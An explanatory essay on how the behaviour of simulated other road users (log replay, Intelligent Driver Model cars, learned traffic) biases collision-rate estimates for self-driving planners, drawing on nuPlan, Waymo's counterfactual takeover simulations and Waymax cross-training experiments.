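# How the behaviour of simulated other agents biases safety evaluations of learned policies

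## Why the other agents in a simulator affect the safety result

A learned policy is a program trained on data to make decisions, such as one that plans a self-driving car's path or an AI agent that handles customers' refunds. Before releasing a policy, developers estimate how often it will fail, largely by running it in a simulated road or conversation. The simulator needs stand-ins for the other people involved, such as other drivers or the customer. Whoever builds the test chooses how these stand-ins behave, and that choice affects the result, so the same car, driving the same way, can crash in one simulator and finish safely in another.

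The policy under test is the decision-maker whose safety the evaluation measures. It may be learned or hand-written. Papers on driving call it the planner and its car the ego vehicle. Background agents are all the other actors in the simulation, whether drivers, pedestrians, game partners or users.

How much the other agents matter depends on the type of test. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,282 hours of human driving in four cities, which offers both main types. In an open-loop test, the recording plays on regardless of what the policy decides, and the score reflects how closely the planned path matches the human driver's. In a closed-loop test, the policy's decision moves the car, and the next decision starts from the car's new position. UrbanDriver, a planner trained to imitate human drivers,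 scored 90 out of 100 in the open-loop test and 68 in the closed-loop test with replayed traffic. A simple hand-written planner scored 30 and 73 respectively. The two scores measure different things, so only the order of the planners can be compared, and that order reversed. The policy cannot cause a crash in an open-loop test, so safety testing needs a closed loop and background agents that behave sensibly around a car driven by a new policy.

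### Kinds of background agent

*Adversarial and Reactive Traffic Entities for Behavior-Realistic Driving Simulation* (Ransiek, Reis and colleagues, 2024) treats a background agent as a function from what the agent observes to what it does next. In log replay, the agent ignores its observations and repeats the recorded movements (or, in a dialogue, the words) of a real person, whatever the policy under test does. Replay is exact as long as the policy copies the recorded driver. Once the policy departs from the recording, the other agents keep moving as if it were where the recorded car was, and engineers call the growing mismatch simulation drift. Replay remains popular. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses reactive traffic for training but log replay for testing, because replay makes the test reproducible and keeps errors in the traffic model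 out of the planner's score.

Learned traffic agents run on a model trained on recorded traffic, whereas rule-based agents follow hand-written formulas. *SimNet* (Bergamini, Ye and colleagues, 2021) trained such a model on 1,000 hours of driving logs. At each step, a neural network takes in one car's surroundings and outputs its steering and speed, and the simulator repeats this for every car. To check that these cars react, the researchers put a stationary car in front of a moving one. The learned car avoided a collision in 97% of scenes, while a car replaying its recorded path never did. But the learned cars follow the recorded traffic less accurately than replay does. After five seconds they were on average 3 m away from where the real ones had been, even when the test car followed its recorded path exactly.

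Adversarial agents are background agents chosen or trained to make the policy under test fail. Testers want them because ordinary logs contain so few dangerous encounters. Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OnCue*, needed encounters in which a hidden road user comes out from behind an obstruction into the test car's path, but found only three by directly replaying 33,648 recorded scenes. Suo, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *MixSim*, instead searched for collisions. They picked 400 cars in highway scenarios, tried up to 75 different routes for each, and in 26.5% of cases found a route that ended with the test car in a collision. Because the search was looking for collisions, that figure doesn't measure how often the test car would crash in traffic. Estimating that rate requires reweighting the results by how often real drivers behave that way.

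In tests of AI agents that talk to people, the background agent is usually a user simulator, a language model that plays the human user. It too can follow a script, imitate real customers or act adversarially.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

The usual formula for rule-based cars is the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced it to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It sets a car's acceleration from moment to moment:

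```
a  = a_max · [ 1 − (v / v0)^4 − (s* / s)^2 ]

s* = s0 + v·T + v·Δv / ( 2·√(a_max · b) )
```

The symbols, with typical values from the freeway simulations:

- `a` is the car's acceleration, negative when it brakes, and `a_max` is the most it will accelerate (0.73 m/s²).
- `v` is its speed, and `v0` is the speed its driver would choose on an empty road (120 km/h).
- `s` is the actual gap to the car ahead, bumper to bumper, and `s*` is the gap the driver wants at that moment.
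- `s0` is the gap in standing traffic (2 m), and `T` is the time headway, the number of seconds the driver likes to stay behind (1.6 s).
- `Δv` is the car's own speed minus the speed of the car ahead, so it is positive when the gap is closing.
- `b` is a comfortable braking rate (1.67 m/s²).

On an empty road `s` is very large, so the last term in the bracket vanishes and the car accelerates less and less until it reaches `v0`. In traffic the last term dominates. Because the formula squares the ratio of wanted to actual gap, a car with only half the gap it wants gets a braking contribution of four times `a_max`, about 2.9 m/s². The wanted gap also grows quickly when the car is closing on the one in front. Treiber and colleagues point out that this makes the model collision-free, because in an emergency the simulated driver brakes harder than necessary to regain control.

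The IDM formula uses only quantities that describe the car itself or the car ahead in the same lane. It has no term for a car alongside, a car crossing at a junction or a pedestrian, and it does not steer. In nuPlan the IDM cars follow the centre line of their lane, while pedestrians and cyclists stay on log replay. The formula's narrow inputs probably explain why researchers describe the model's behaviour so differently. Ransiek and colleagues find rule-based agents overly accommodating because the agents often stop to avoid a collision. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows IDM cars at junctions forcing their way across the test car's path. Both descriptions fit a model that yields to the car in front but does not react to traffic from the side. The effect on planners can be sizeable. One planner tested by Peng and colleagues had a collision rate of 1.53% with log replay, 2.33%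 with IDM cars and 1.45% with learned agents.

### Evaluation bias

Let R(policy, others) be the probability that a policy has a crash, or some other specified failure, when it meets a given population of other people or agents in a given set of situations. The evaluation bias is then

```
bias = R(policy, simulated others) − R(policy, real others)
```

A positive bias means the simulator makes the policy look more dangerous than it is, and a negative bias means it makes the policy look safer. The situations have to be the same in simulation and in reality, or the difference will also include the effects of things like heavier traffic.

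Testers seldom know R(policy, real others), which is why they need the simulator. They can usually replace one kind of background agent with another and see whether the failure rate changes. If it does, at least one of the two rates must be biased, but testers can't determine which from the comparison alone.

Bias would be fairly harmless for choosing between policies if it were the same for all of them. For two policies A and B,

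```
measured difference = true difference + (bias of A − bias of B)
```

so a shared bias cancels. There is little reason to expect it to be shared. The bias comes from how a particular policy interacts with particular background agents, and it can even have opposite signs for two policies. A cautious planner that slows down a lot will suffer among replayed cars that drive into it from behind. A pushy one will do well among cars that always brake for it. When the two biases differ by more than the true difference between the policies, and in the wrong direction, the test ranks them in the wrong order.

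Suo and colleagues report a case in which changing the simulated traffic reversed which of two test cars had the lower collision rate. In their highway scenarios, one test car braked and then followed its lane, while the other ran a planner configured to be aggressive. With replayed traffic, the collision rate was 2.92% for the braking car and 2.01% for the aggressive one. With MixSim's learned traffic, the rates were 1.28% and 1.42%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the rate counts every simulated car that collided, so it measures the test car only indirectly, and the gap under MixSim is only 0.14 percentage points. Another learned traffic model in the comparison, trained by simpler imitation, kept the same order as replay, with 4.70% for the braking car and 3.99% for the aggressive one.

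Training can produce the same sort of dependence. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a policy that trained among cars under learned control and then succeeded less often among replayed ones. The suggested reason is that its merges relied on the other driver making room. Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that a planner built on IDM may have an unfair advantage in IDM traffic.

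### One braking car, four followers

A small calculation shows how much a single background agent can affect the safety result. The test car and a follower 20 m behind it are both travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The test car brakes at 3 m/s² to a stop. The recorded car it replaces never braked.

The test car needs 5 s and 37.5 m to stop, so a follower that starts 20 m behind it has 57.5 m in which to stop. A replayed follower keeps its speed, so the gap has shrunk by 1.5t² metres after t seconds and closes at t = √(20/1.5), or about 3.7 s.

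If the follower has a human driver who brakes at 4 m/s² after a reaction time of r seconds, the car travels 15r metres before braking and another 28.1 m while braking. With r = 1, the total is 43.1 m, and the car stops about 14 m short of a collision. With r = 3, the total would be 73.1 m, so the car crashes. The car has 57.5 m in which to stop, so it avoids a crash only if 15r + 28.1 is less than 57.5, which requires a reaction time of just under 2 s or less.

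An IDM follower with the freeway values has no reaction time, so it starts to slow down immediately. It never brakes harder than about 2.7 m/s² and stops about 2 m behind the vehicle ahead.

| Follower | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Log replay | Hits the test car after about 3.7 s, closing at 11 m/s |
| Human, reacts in 1 s | Stops about 14 m short |
| Human, reacts in 3 s | Hits the test car after about 3.8 s, closing at 8 m/s |
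| IDM | No collision |

The policy under test did the same thing in every row. Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of real followers in this situation would take longer than 2 s to react. Then R(policy, real others) is 0.03. Log replay gives 1, a bias of +0.97, and IDM gives 0, a bias of −0.03. IDM is far closer, but estimating zero risk when the true rate is 3% is also a serious error in a safety evaluation.

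The problem also appears in recorded traffic. Ma and colleagues trained a planner to respond to hazards that emerge from behind obstructions, then tested it in 148 encounters from Waymo's open driving data, with the other road users on log replay. It made contact with the road user in question 20 percentage points more often than a control planner did. But in 109 of the 148 encounters that road user was following from behind, so the extra contacts could come from either worse driving or slower driving. To separate the two, they also counted only the contacts that were the planner's fault, and reran the encounters with followers that brake but see the test car with a delay of either 0.1 s or 1 s.

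A common fix is to count only at-fault collisions, as nuPlan's closed-loop score does. This removes most of the false alarms from rear collisions, but it also excludes some crashes that the tested policy could have prevented. If the test car in the example braked for a shadow, the slow follower would be formally to blame, even though a better planner in the test car would have avoided the crash. Similar distortions can arise during training. Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *TreeIRL* that a policy trained among replayed cars can become excessively cautious about rear collisions, while one trained among simple reactive cars can learn no caution about them at all.

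### How log replay can hide danger

Log replay can overstate safety as well as understate it, because human reactions are not always helpful. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes its safety score under replay as a lower bound on safety, because the other vehicles do not react. That is right in cases like the braking car, where replay leaves out only the following car's braking, but not in general.

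Replayed cars never react badly to the test car, because they follow their recorded paths whatever it does. Suppose the test car creeps halfway into a junction and stops. A real driver coming the other way might swerve into the next lane, or brake so hard that the car behind hits them. The replayed car continues along its recorded path, and if that path clears the test car by half a metre, the simulator records no incident. The recording may also include a driver who slowed to let the original car in. In the replay, that driver slows for the test car too, however little warning the policy gives.

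Bergamini and colleagues ran one imitation-trained planner in both log replay and their learned traffic. Rear collisions fell from 60 in replay to 2 in the learned traffic, much as expected from the braking example. But side collisions rose from 4 to 9, and cases of passiveness, in which the planner fails to get going when it should, rose from 32 to 124. When the researchers looked at individual failures, they found that some of the rear collisions in replay were false alarms. Others were the result of real mistakes, in which the planner failed to start at a green light and the replayed car behind drove into it.

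That could account for part of the rise in passiveness, but not all of it, because the increase of 92 is larger than the total number of rear collisions. The rest revealed a fault that nobody had reported before. The planner would not start at an intersection if the cars around it were standing still. It had apparently learned from its training data to move off when the cars around it do. In log replay those cars always move off as they did in the recording, so the planner does too, and the fault doesn't show.

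The count of 124 is probably too high. The learned traffic was trained by the same kind of imitation as the planner, and Bergamini and colleagues confirmed that it also tends to wait, so standoffs in which no car moves first are likely to be more common in their simulator than on a street. The count is therefore doubtful in both simulators, though the fault in the planner seems real. Learned agents remove many of the collisions that replay produces when the test car leaves the recorded path, as *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) found, but they introduce other errors.

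### Why road testing does not replace simulation

Bergamini and colleagues give the main objections to testing on real roads instead of with simulated people. Road testing is slow and expensive, and it can take thousands or even millions of miles. No car meets exactly the same situation twice, so two versions of a planner never face the same test.

Crashes are also so rare that measuring their rate on real roads takes a great many miles. Because of the gap between simulation and reality, Tomov and colleagues drove their planners for more than 500 miles in and around Las Vegas. That distance can reveal a good deal about comfort and ordinary mistakes, but it is far too short to measure crash risk. Even 500 miles without a crash would rule out, at 95% confidence, only crash rates higher than about one every 170 miles.

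Road tests of unproven planners also have a safety driver on board, who takes over when something starts to go wrong. The record therefore doesn't show what the testers most want to know, which is whether there would have been a crash. That depends on what the planner would have done next and how the people around it would have responded, which the testers have to go back to a simulator to estimate.

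## Waymo's simulations of what would have happened without a safety driver

In October 2020 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, published estimates of what would have happened if its safety drivers had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) lists every contact, real or simulated, between a Waymo car and another road user or object around Phoenix, Arizona. It covers 6.1 million miles driven with a safety driver in 2019, and 65,000 miles driven with nobody at the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020. Of the 47 contacts, 18 were real and 29 were simulated. A simulated contact is one that Waymo predicted would have occurred if the safety driver had left the software in control.

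The 29 simulated contacts, more than half of those in the public safety record, each depend on an assumption about what another driver, cyclist or pedestrian would have done next. In two of these cases, a real contact also happened after the operator took over, but the researchers listed the simulated version because it was somewhat worse. The figures describe Waymo's 2019 software and don't show how its cars drive now.

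### From takeover to simulated contact

The method has four steps:

1. The simulator starts from the car's position, speed and acceleration at the takeover and runs the driving software on the recorded sensor data, to work out where the car would have gone. Schwall and colleagues used the software version that was on the car that day, because later versions had benefited from these same events.
2. The simulator compares this new path with the recorded paths of everyone nearby. At this stage the others are on log replay.
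3. Where two paths overlap, a model of human collision avoidance replaces the other road user's recorded movements.
4. If the two still touch, the event goes on the list, and the researchers estimate its severity from the speed and angle of impact and from what the car hit.

Schwall and colleagues illustrate the third step with a car that slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator judges that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed, so the driver behind never needs to brake. In the simulation, the software keeps slowing and the car behind, which repeats its recorded motion, hits it. A real driver would probably have slowed too. The model therefore makes the car behind brake or swerve after a response time, and the event counts only if the cars still make contact.

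Waymo keeps the details of its response models private, but Schwall and colleagues outline them. The simulated person starts with an expectation of how the situation will develop and reacts when the car's movement violates it. Response time and how hard a person can brake or steer limit the reaction. Waymo calibrated the models on recorded collisions and near-collisions between people. It has separate versions for heavy trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, and for different triggers, such as a car braking ahead or somebody appearing from behind an obstruction.

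*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, a companion paper released the same month (Waymo, 2020), rates the credibility of this approach as very high because the real software was driving the real car until the takeover. This is reasonable, since the simulation runs for only a few seconds and drift has little time to build up. But what happens in those few seconds determines whether there is a contact, and Waymo acknowledges a fair degree of uncertainty about how people would have reacted.

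Waymo applies the response model only after log replay has shown an overlap, so the model can remove a contact or change its severity, but it can't add one. Log replay misses collisions caused by a bad human reaction, so the count omits them, and nobody outside Waymo can estimate how many there are.

It's also hard to tell how much the response model changed the number of simulated contacts, because Schwall and colleagues don't report how many takeovers had an overlap in the second step. More than 99.9% of takeovers ended without a simulated contact, which implies at least 27,000 takeovers, most of them for reasons unrelated to safety. Since 29 contacts remained, the response model would have lowered the total by only 6 if there were 35 overlaps, but by 2,971 if there were 3,000.

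### One reaction where real drivers would have many

Real drivers react to the same situation at different speeds, partly because some of them are looking elsewhere. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge this, but for "transparency and simplicity" they used deterministic models, which always respond the same way to the same situation. Their simulation of each takeover therefore shows either a collision or no collision, rather than the probability of a collision across a population of real drivers.

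To see what this does to the total, let p_i be the probability that a real road user would have collided with the car after takeover i. Suppose that only reaction time varies between people, and that the model uses the median reaction time. Then

```
expected contacts = p_1 + p_2 + ... + p_n

counted contacts  = number of takeovers with p_i > 0.5
```

Two hundred takeovers with a 2% chance of collision each would lead to four collisions on average, but the model counts none. It counts five collisions for five takeovers with an 80% chance each, which would also lead to four on average. The model can therefore undercount or overcount collisions, but conflicts with a low chance of collision are much more common than those with a high chance, so I expect this error to produce an undercount.

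 Schwall and colleagues don't say whether their fixed response is a median one, which leaves the direction uncertain.

A yes-or-no count can also mislead a developer who is comparing two software versions. An update that raises the chance of a collision from 1% to 40% leaves the count unchanged, while one that lowers the chance from 55% to 45% reduces the count by one.

Outside Waymo, *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) shows how much the choice of follower can affect the result. In a similar what-if design, the simulator copied a scene with one car following another and made the leader brake in the copy. The default IDM follower keeps such a large gap that there were no contacts. The researchers then drew followers from a range between timid and aggressive, ran 4,200 braking tests, and reported the smallest gap in each test as well as the contacts.

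According to its companion paper, Waymo also used probabilistic models internally. Schwall and colleagues suggest that probabilities could improve the published method.

In one case the researchers assumed that the other driver would not react at all. Late at night, this driver was coming the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane. In the simulation the Waymo car braked to a complete stop and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Schwall and colleagues kept the other car on its recorded path because they judged that its driver was badly impaired or tired. That judgement seems reasonable, but it accounts for one of the five simulated contacts severe enough to set off an airbag.

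### Why the real and simulated collisions differ in type

The real and simulated contacts are very different in kind:

| Type of contact | Real | Simulated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled (crossing or turning vehicles) | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touches the stopped car | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

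Schwall and colleagues don't analyse this difference, so the explanations that follow are inferences from their descriptions of the events.

The simplest explanation is that an operator can seldom prevent another driver from running into the back of the car. In eight of the 14 real rear-end collisions, the Waymo car had stopped or was gently slowing for a signal or for traffic. In four more, it was waiting or nearly stationary at a right turn. The operator could do little in these cases. But when a truck fails to stop at a stop sign, the operator can see it coming and brake or swerve, so the collision can appear only in the simulation. This difference would produce much the same table even if the response model were perfect.

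If the response model made following drivers too capable, that would also leave few simulated rear-end contacts. There were two, and another vehicle hit the Waymo car in only one of them. In the other, a driver cut in and braked hard for no visible reason, and the simulated Waymo car touched that vehicle's rear bumper at 1 mph. By contrast, 14 real drivers hit a Waymo car from behind, one of them doing 57 mph in a 35 mph zone. A driver paying ordinary attention would probably have stopped in time in many of those cases. Waymo could test whether its simulated followers are too capable by running the response model on the 14 real collisions and counting how many it reproduces.

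The simulation may also have produced too many angled contacts. In four of the 14, the Waymo car was slowing to turn right with its indicator on when another driver tried to pass it on the right. The operator took over, but in simulation the software made the turn. Whether the cars would have touched depends on how quickly the passing driver braked, so a simulated driver who reacts more slowly than most real ones would turn near misses into contacts.

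All three explanations could be true at once. The number of overlaps of each type before the response model was applied would help distinguish them.

Schwall and colleagues call the simulations informative but not definitive. They warn that some of the simulated collisions might not have happened in reality, and that some events without simulated contact might have been collisions if the other person had been distracted at the critical moment. They also note that better models of people could change the results, that they did not simulate any impact after the first, and that 6.1 million miles is too few to estimate the rate of severe crashes.

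### Modelled people as benchmark drivers

Waymo's next studies started from real fatal crashes. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. The study then ran 91 simulations, each replacing one human driver with Waymo's software.

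In 52 of these, the software took the place of the road user whose unexpected move had started the crash, and it avoided every collision. This is not very surprising, since a car that obeys signals and stays in its lane doesn't make most of those moves. In the other 39, it replaced the person who had to respond, avoiding the collision in 82% of them and reducing the risk of serious injury in another 10%. The remaining 8% ended much as the original crash had, and in all of those another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. The method again produced one outcome per simulation. Scanlon and colleagues also caution that driverless cars may have kinds of crashes that a sample of human crashes doesn't contain.

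Many of the drivers in those crashes were impaired, which makes them an easy standard to beat. A follow-up, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022), compared the software with a simulated driver called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". NIEON starts each conflict with the Waymo car's speed and position, so the comparison covers only the emergency response. In 16 conflicts, none of which involved being hit from behind, the software prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. The software removed an estimated 93% of the serious injury risk, against 84% for NIEON. The difference of two collisions is small, although the software also reduced injury risk more than NIEON in every case.

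The NIEON study improves on fixed reaction times by using a response time that depends on how the situation develops. According to the study, how soon people react depends on how urgent the situation looks, and it is often unclear when to start measuring. A reaction time measured in one kind of conflict may therefore be wrong for another. Later research on models of how drivers respond includes *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025).

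An idealised human driver who is never distracted, when placed behind the test car, avoids collisions that real people would have, so the test car looks safer than it is. Using the same driver as a benchmark has the opposite effect and makes the test car look worse in comparison with people, because no real population drives that well.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo used NIEON before starting driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The software had to match or beat NIEON across groups of similar scenarios, more than 13,000 in all, and it did. But in one group, in which a pedestrian crosses in front of the car, the new release had more simulated collisions than the previous one, even though it braked earlier and harder. The previous release had braked lightly and passed close to the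 pedestrian. Kusano and colleagues considered the new behaviour more conservative and kept it.

The pedestrian's behaviour is a likely cause, though they don't give it as one. Waymo built most of these scenarios from sensor recordings made on a test track, so the pedestrian presumably kept walking at the recorded pace while the car arrived later than before. A real pedestrian might have seen the car braking and adjusted.

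Waymo also used simulated takeovers to find gaps in its scenario library. This use depends less on the accuracy of the human model, because it hardly matters here whether the chance of a real collision was 20% or 80%. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions that followed takeovers and found that the library did not cover 106 of them. Many of these involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways, and Waymo added more scenarios.

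### What the driverless record can check

Waymo's safety page reports 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The count uses real crashes that Waymo reported to the federal road safety regulator, not simulated ones. Waymo describes these figures as a retrospective check and says it judges a car's readiness by the methods in its Safety Case, its structured argument that the car is safe enough.

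The size of the reduction depends heavily on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the human benchmark, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. *Rise of the machines*, an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found a similar pattern. Waymo's driverless cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Overall, their rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower. Carrier Management (2026), a trade publication, reports that this figure is based on about 50 million miles and that the rate in Austin was 4% higher than for human drivers, though on a small sample.

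This supports the idea that the car in front has limited power to prevent rear-end collisions. It is weaker evidence on whether the 2019 simulations were accurate, but the crash rates can be roughly compared. The 2020 list has five angled contacts severe enough to set off an airbag, four of them simulated, or about 0.8 per million miles. The driverless cars have since had 12 airbag crashes with other vehicles at intersections, or about 0.04 per million miles. The 2020 list also has two rear-end airbag crashes, both real. The rate of these crashes fell much less, from about 0.3 to 0.13 per million miles.

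The mostly simulated collision type fell by a factor of about 18, and the real type by a factor of less than three. Better driving at intersections could explain all of this, but overcounting of crossing collisions in the 2019 simulations would produce the same pattern, and the published data can't rule that out. The cities and crash categories also differ, and the early counts are tiny.

No published study appears to check Waymo's simulated contacts against real outcomes. The closest is a test that Kusano and colleagues describe, in which Waymo repeated about 70 scenarios on a track with soft dummies in place of pedestrians and cyclists. The simulator passed if it produced at least as many collisions as the track did and if, in most cases, the simulated car was level with or ahead of the real one. The test checks how the car sees and brakes, but it can't check the model of human reactions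 because the dummies don't react to the car.

Nobody can observe what would have happened if an operator had not taken over, but the contact rate with operators, including simulated contacts, can be compared with the driverless rate. The 2020 list has 46 real and simulated contacts in 6.1 million miles with operators. At that rate, about half a contact would be expected in the 65,000 driverless miles. There was one, when another driver hit the Waymo car from behind. That is consistent with the expected number, but 65,000 miles is too few for a strong test. Four million driverless miles would bring about 30 contacts at the same rate, enough for a useful comparison if Waymo published the simulated rate for the same software and streets. Its cars have since driven 92 million driverless miles in Phoenix alone.

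## Waymax: a policy trained among cars that always stop

Waymo's 2020 estimates came from testing finished software among simulated people. Many newer policies also learn to drive among simulated people, so the background agents can affect both what a policy learns and how it scores. In *Waymax*, Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023) varied the training and evaluation agents separately. The experiment was a small demonstration of Waymax, a fast driving simulator from Waymo and Google DeepMind. The policies were weak even for 2023, and the researchers expected later work to improve on them considerably, so the changes in collision rates between conditions matter more than the rates themselves.

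### The cross-test

Each run starts from a recorded scene in Waymo's open driving data and lasts about eight seconds. The policy was a deep Q-network, or DQN. For every available combination of acceleration and steering, it estimates the total future reward, and it learns these estimates by trial and error. Its reward at each step was

```
reward = −[collision] − [off the road]
```

where each bracket is 1 if the event is happening and 0 if not. The policy earned nothing for making progress.

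Fu and colleagues trained the DQN for 30 million steps, either with the other cars on log replay or with IDM cars, and tested each resulting policy in both kinds of traffic. An IDM car in Waymax keeps to its recorded path and changes only its speed, so it brakes when the test car is in front of it. The table gives the mean ± standard deviation over three training runs.

| Traffic in training | Traffic in test | Collision rate | Route progress |
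| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log replay | Log replay | 8.67% ± 0.97 | 194% ± 27 |
| Log replay | IDM | 4.91% ± 0.70 | 215% ± 38 |
| IDM | Log replay | 25.15% ± 0.76 | 163% ± 5 |
| IDM | IDM | 6.50% ± 0.31 | 178% ± 6 |

The policy trained with IDM cars collided in a quarter of the replay runs. Fu and colleagues describe this as over four times its collision rate with IDM cars, but the ratio in the table is 3.9.

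Route progress compares the distance the policy drove along the route with the distance the recorded human driver covered. It can exceed 100% because the policy may drive past the point where the human's recording ended. These policies mostly went much further than the human, though scenes where the human barely moved can inflate the average.

### Avoidance that the policy never had to learn

IDM cars prevent some collisions during the test itself. The clearest evidence comes from the replay-trained policy, whose collision rate fell from 8.67% to 4.91% when it was tested among IDM cars. It had not trained with them, so it can't have adapted to them.

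IDM cars also change what a policy learns. Suppose the policy pulls out in front of an approaching car. In replay, the car hits it and the policy loses at least one point. In IDM traffic, the car brakes and the policy loses nothing, so pulling out scores as well as waiting. Fu and colleagues suggest that the policy overfits to the easier IDM cars or exploits them. It probably never learned to give way, rather than learning to exploit them, since this reward gave it nothing for making others brake. A reward for progress would give it a reason to push in.

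Testing with IDM cars hides most of this deficit. The IDM-trained policy was 16.5 percentage points worse than the replay-trained one in replay, but only 1.6 points worse in IDM traffic, where the other cars did much of the collision avoidance for both policies. With three training runs per policy, the 16.5-point gap far exceeds the variation between runs, but the 1.6-point gap is only modest evidence of a difference.

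When both policies were tested in the same traffic, the IDM-trained policy did worse than the replay-trained one, whichever kind of traffic was used. Developers commonly train and test a policy with the same background agents. A developer who did so here would see only two of the four results, 8.67% for the replay-trained policy and 6.50% for the IDM-trained one, and would wrongly conclude that the IDM-trained policy was safer.

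Replay is also a biased test, since one of the policies had trained in it. That policy may have learned to keep ahead of cars behind it that never brake, which would help it in replay and hardly anywhere else. Its higher route progress fits this explanation, though that progress varied a lot between runs. But familiarity with replay can't fully explain its better results, because it also did better among IDM cars.

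The table doesn't show how much of the 25.15% is bad driving, because Waymax records a collision whenever the outlines of two road users overlap, regardless of which one drove into the other. The IDM-trained policy may have pulled out in front of replayed cars, which would be dangerous on a real road. It may also have braked without allowing for the cars behind, because they had always stopped during training. Human drivers would usually avoid hitting it in that case, but replayed cars can't react.

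### Whether the true rate lies between replay and IDM

It is tempting to read the two tests as bounds. Replayed cars never get out of the way and IDM cars brake without fail, so the collision rate among real people should fall somewhere between, from 6.50% to 25.15% for the IDM-trained policy. In the same situations,

```
R(policy, real others) = R(policy, replay)
                         − rate of collisions that real reactions prevent
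                         + rate of collisions that real reactions cause
```

The collision rate in replay is an upper bound only if real drivers' reactions prevent at least as many collisions as they cause. This is plausible for collisions overall but can fail for a particular type. Bergamini and colleagues, for example, found fewer collisions overall in learned traffic than in replay, but more side collisions.

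The lower bound holds only if IDM cars do at least as well as real drivers overall, counting any collisions the IDM cars cause. Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt this in *V-Max*, which presents a training framework built on Waymax. In Waymax's default setup, an IDM car that reaches the end of its recorded path continues in a straight line, whatever the shape of the road. A parked car is already at the end of its path, so it drives off too. Charraut and colleagues considered this so unrealistic that they left the IDM test out of their experiments.

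Together, the two bounds imply that no policy should collide more often with IDM cars than in replay, which can be checked without real drivers. *CorrectionPlanner* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested five learned planners both ways in Waymax. The last column gives each planner's progress in the IDM test relative to the recorded driver's.

| Planner | Collisions with IDM | Collisions in replay | Progress |
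| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SMART | 2.36% | 4.30% | 91.3% |
| CorrectionPlanner | 1.68% | 2.43% | 94.2% |
| PlanT | 2.94% | 3.02% | 95.9% |
| EasyChauffeur-PPO | 4.71% | 4.53% | 97.9% |
| LatentDrive | 3.27% | 3.11% | 98.7% |

Two of the five collided slightly more often with IDM cars. The differences are under 0.2 percentage points and the table has no error margins, so this is weak evidence on its own. But one planner that Peng and colleagues tested in nuPlan showed a larger difference in the same direction. The bounds may hold for a given policy, but they aren't reliable in general.

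In the table, the slower planners show a larger increase in collisions when replayed cars replace IDM cars. We would expect this if replayed cars were rear-ending planners that lag behind the recording, but five planners are too few to establish this. The ranking also changes, since SMART had the second-lowest collision rate with IDM cars and the second-highest in replay.

### Filtering out collisions that weren't the policy's fault

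Researchers noticed early on that many failures in replay came from the test method. *One Thousand and One Hours* (Houston, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested an imitation-trained planner in 25-second replays. The benchmark proposal *nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021) attributes the "vast majority of interventions" in that closed-loop study to traffic that didn't react.

The original wording supports a somewhat weaker claim. Houston and colleagues say that limitations of replay dominated the total errors, without giving a number. Those limitations also include cases in which the test car drifted so far from its recorded position that its view of the scene became unusable, which reactive traffic wouldn't fix. They left out all the errors caused by replay and counted only those caused by the planner.

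Later benchmarks automate this judgement with at-fault rules. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, set out a version based on nuPlan's:

| Contact | Test car at fault? |
| --- | --- |
| Test car is standing still | No |
| Other vehicle is standing still | Yes |
| Other vehicle is ahead and the test car is closing on it | Yes |
| Other vehicle is behind | Only during a lane change |
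| Contact from the side | Only during a lane change |
| Contact with a pedestrian or cyclist | Yes |

The rules can make a large difference. Charraut and colleagues report both counts for the same policies in replay. Two policies use reinforcement learning (SAC and PPO) and one imitates human drivers. PDM is a hand-written planner that tries several IDM-style plans and picks the best.

| Policy | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Share removed |
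| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC | 1.74% | 1.17% | 33% |
| PDM | 4.70% | 1.11% | 76% |
| PPO | 7.81% | 5.57% | 29% |
| Imitation | 13.14% | 4.49% | 66% |

PDM had well over twice SAC's collision rate before filtering and about the same rate after it. The imitation policy went from much worse than PPO to somewhat better. If the rules removed similar shares from the Waymax result, the 25.15% would fall to between 6% and 18%. The true figure could lie outside that range, since none of these policies was trained among IDM cars.

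Under at-fault rules, blame depends mainly on the contact itself and little on what led up to it. A planner that is standing still is not blamed, so these rules would filter out the real mistakes that Bergamini and colleagues found at green lights along with the false alarms.

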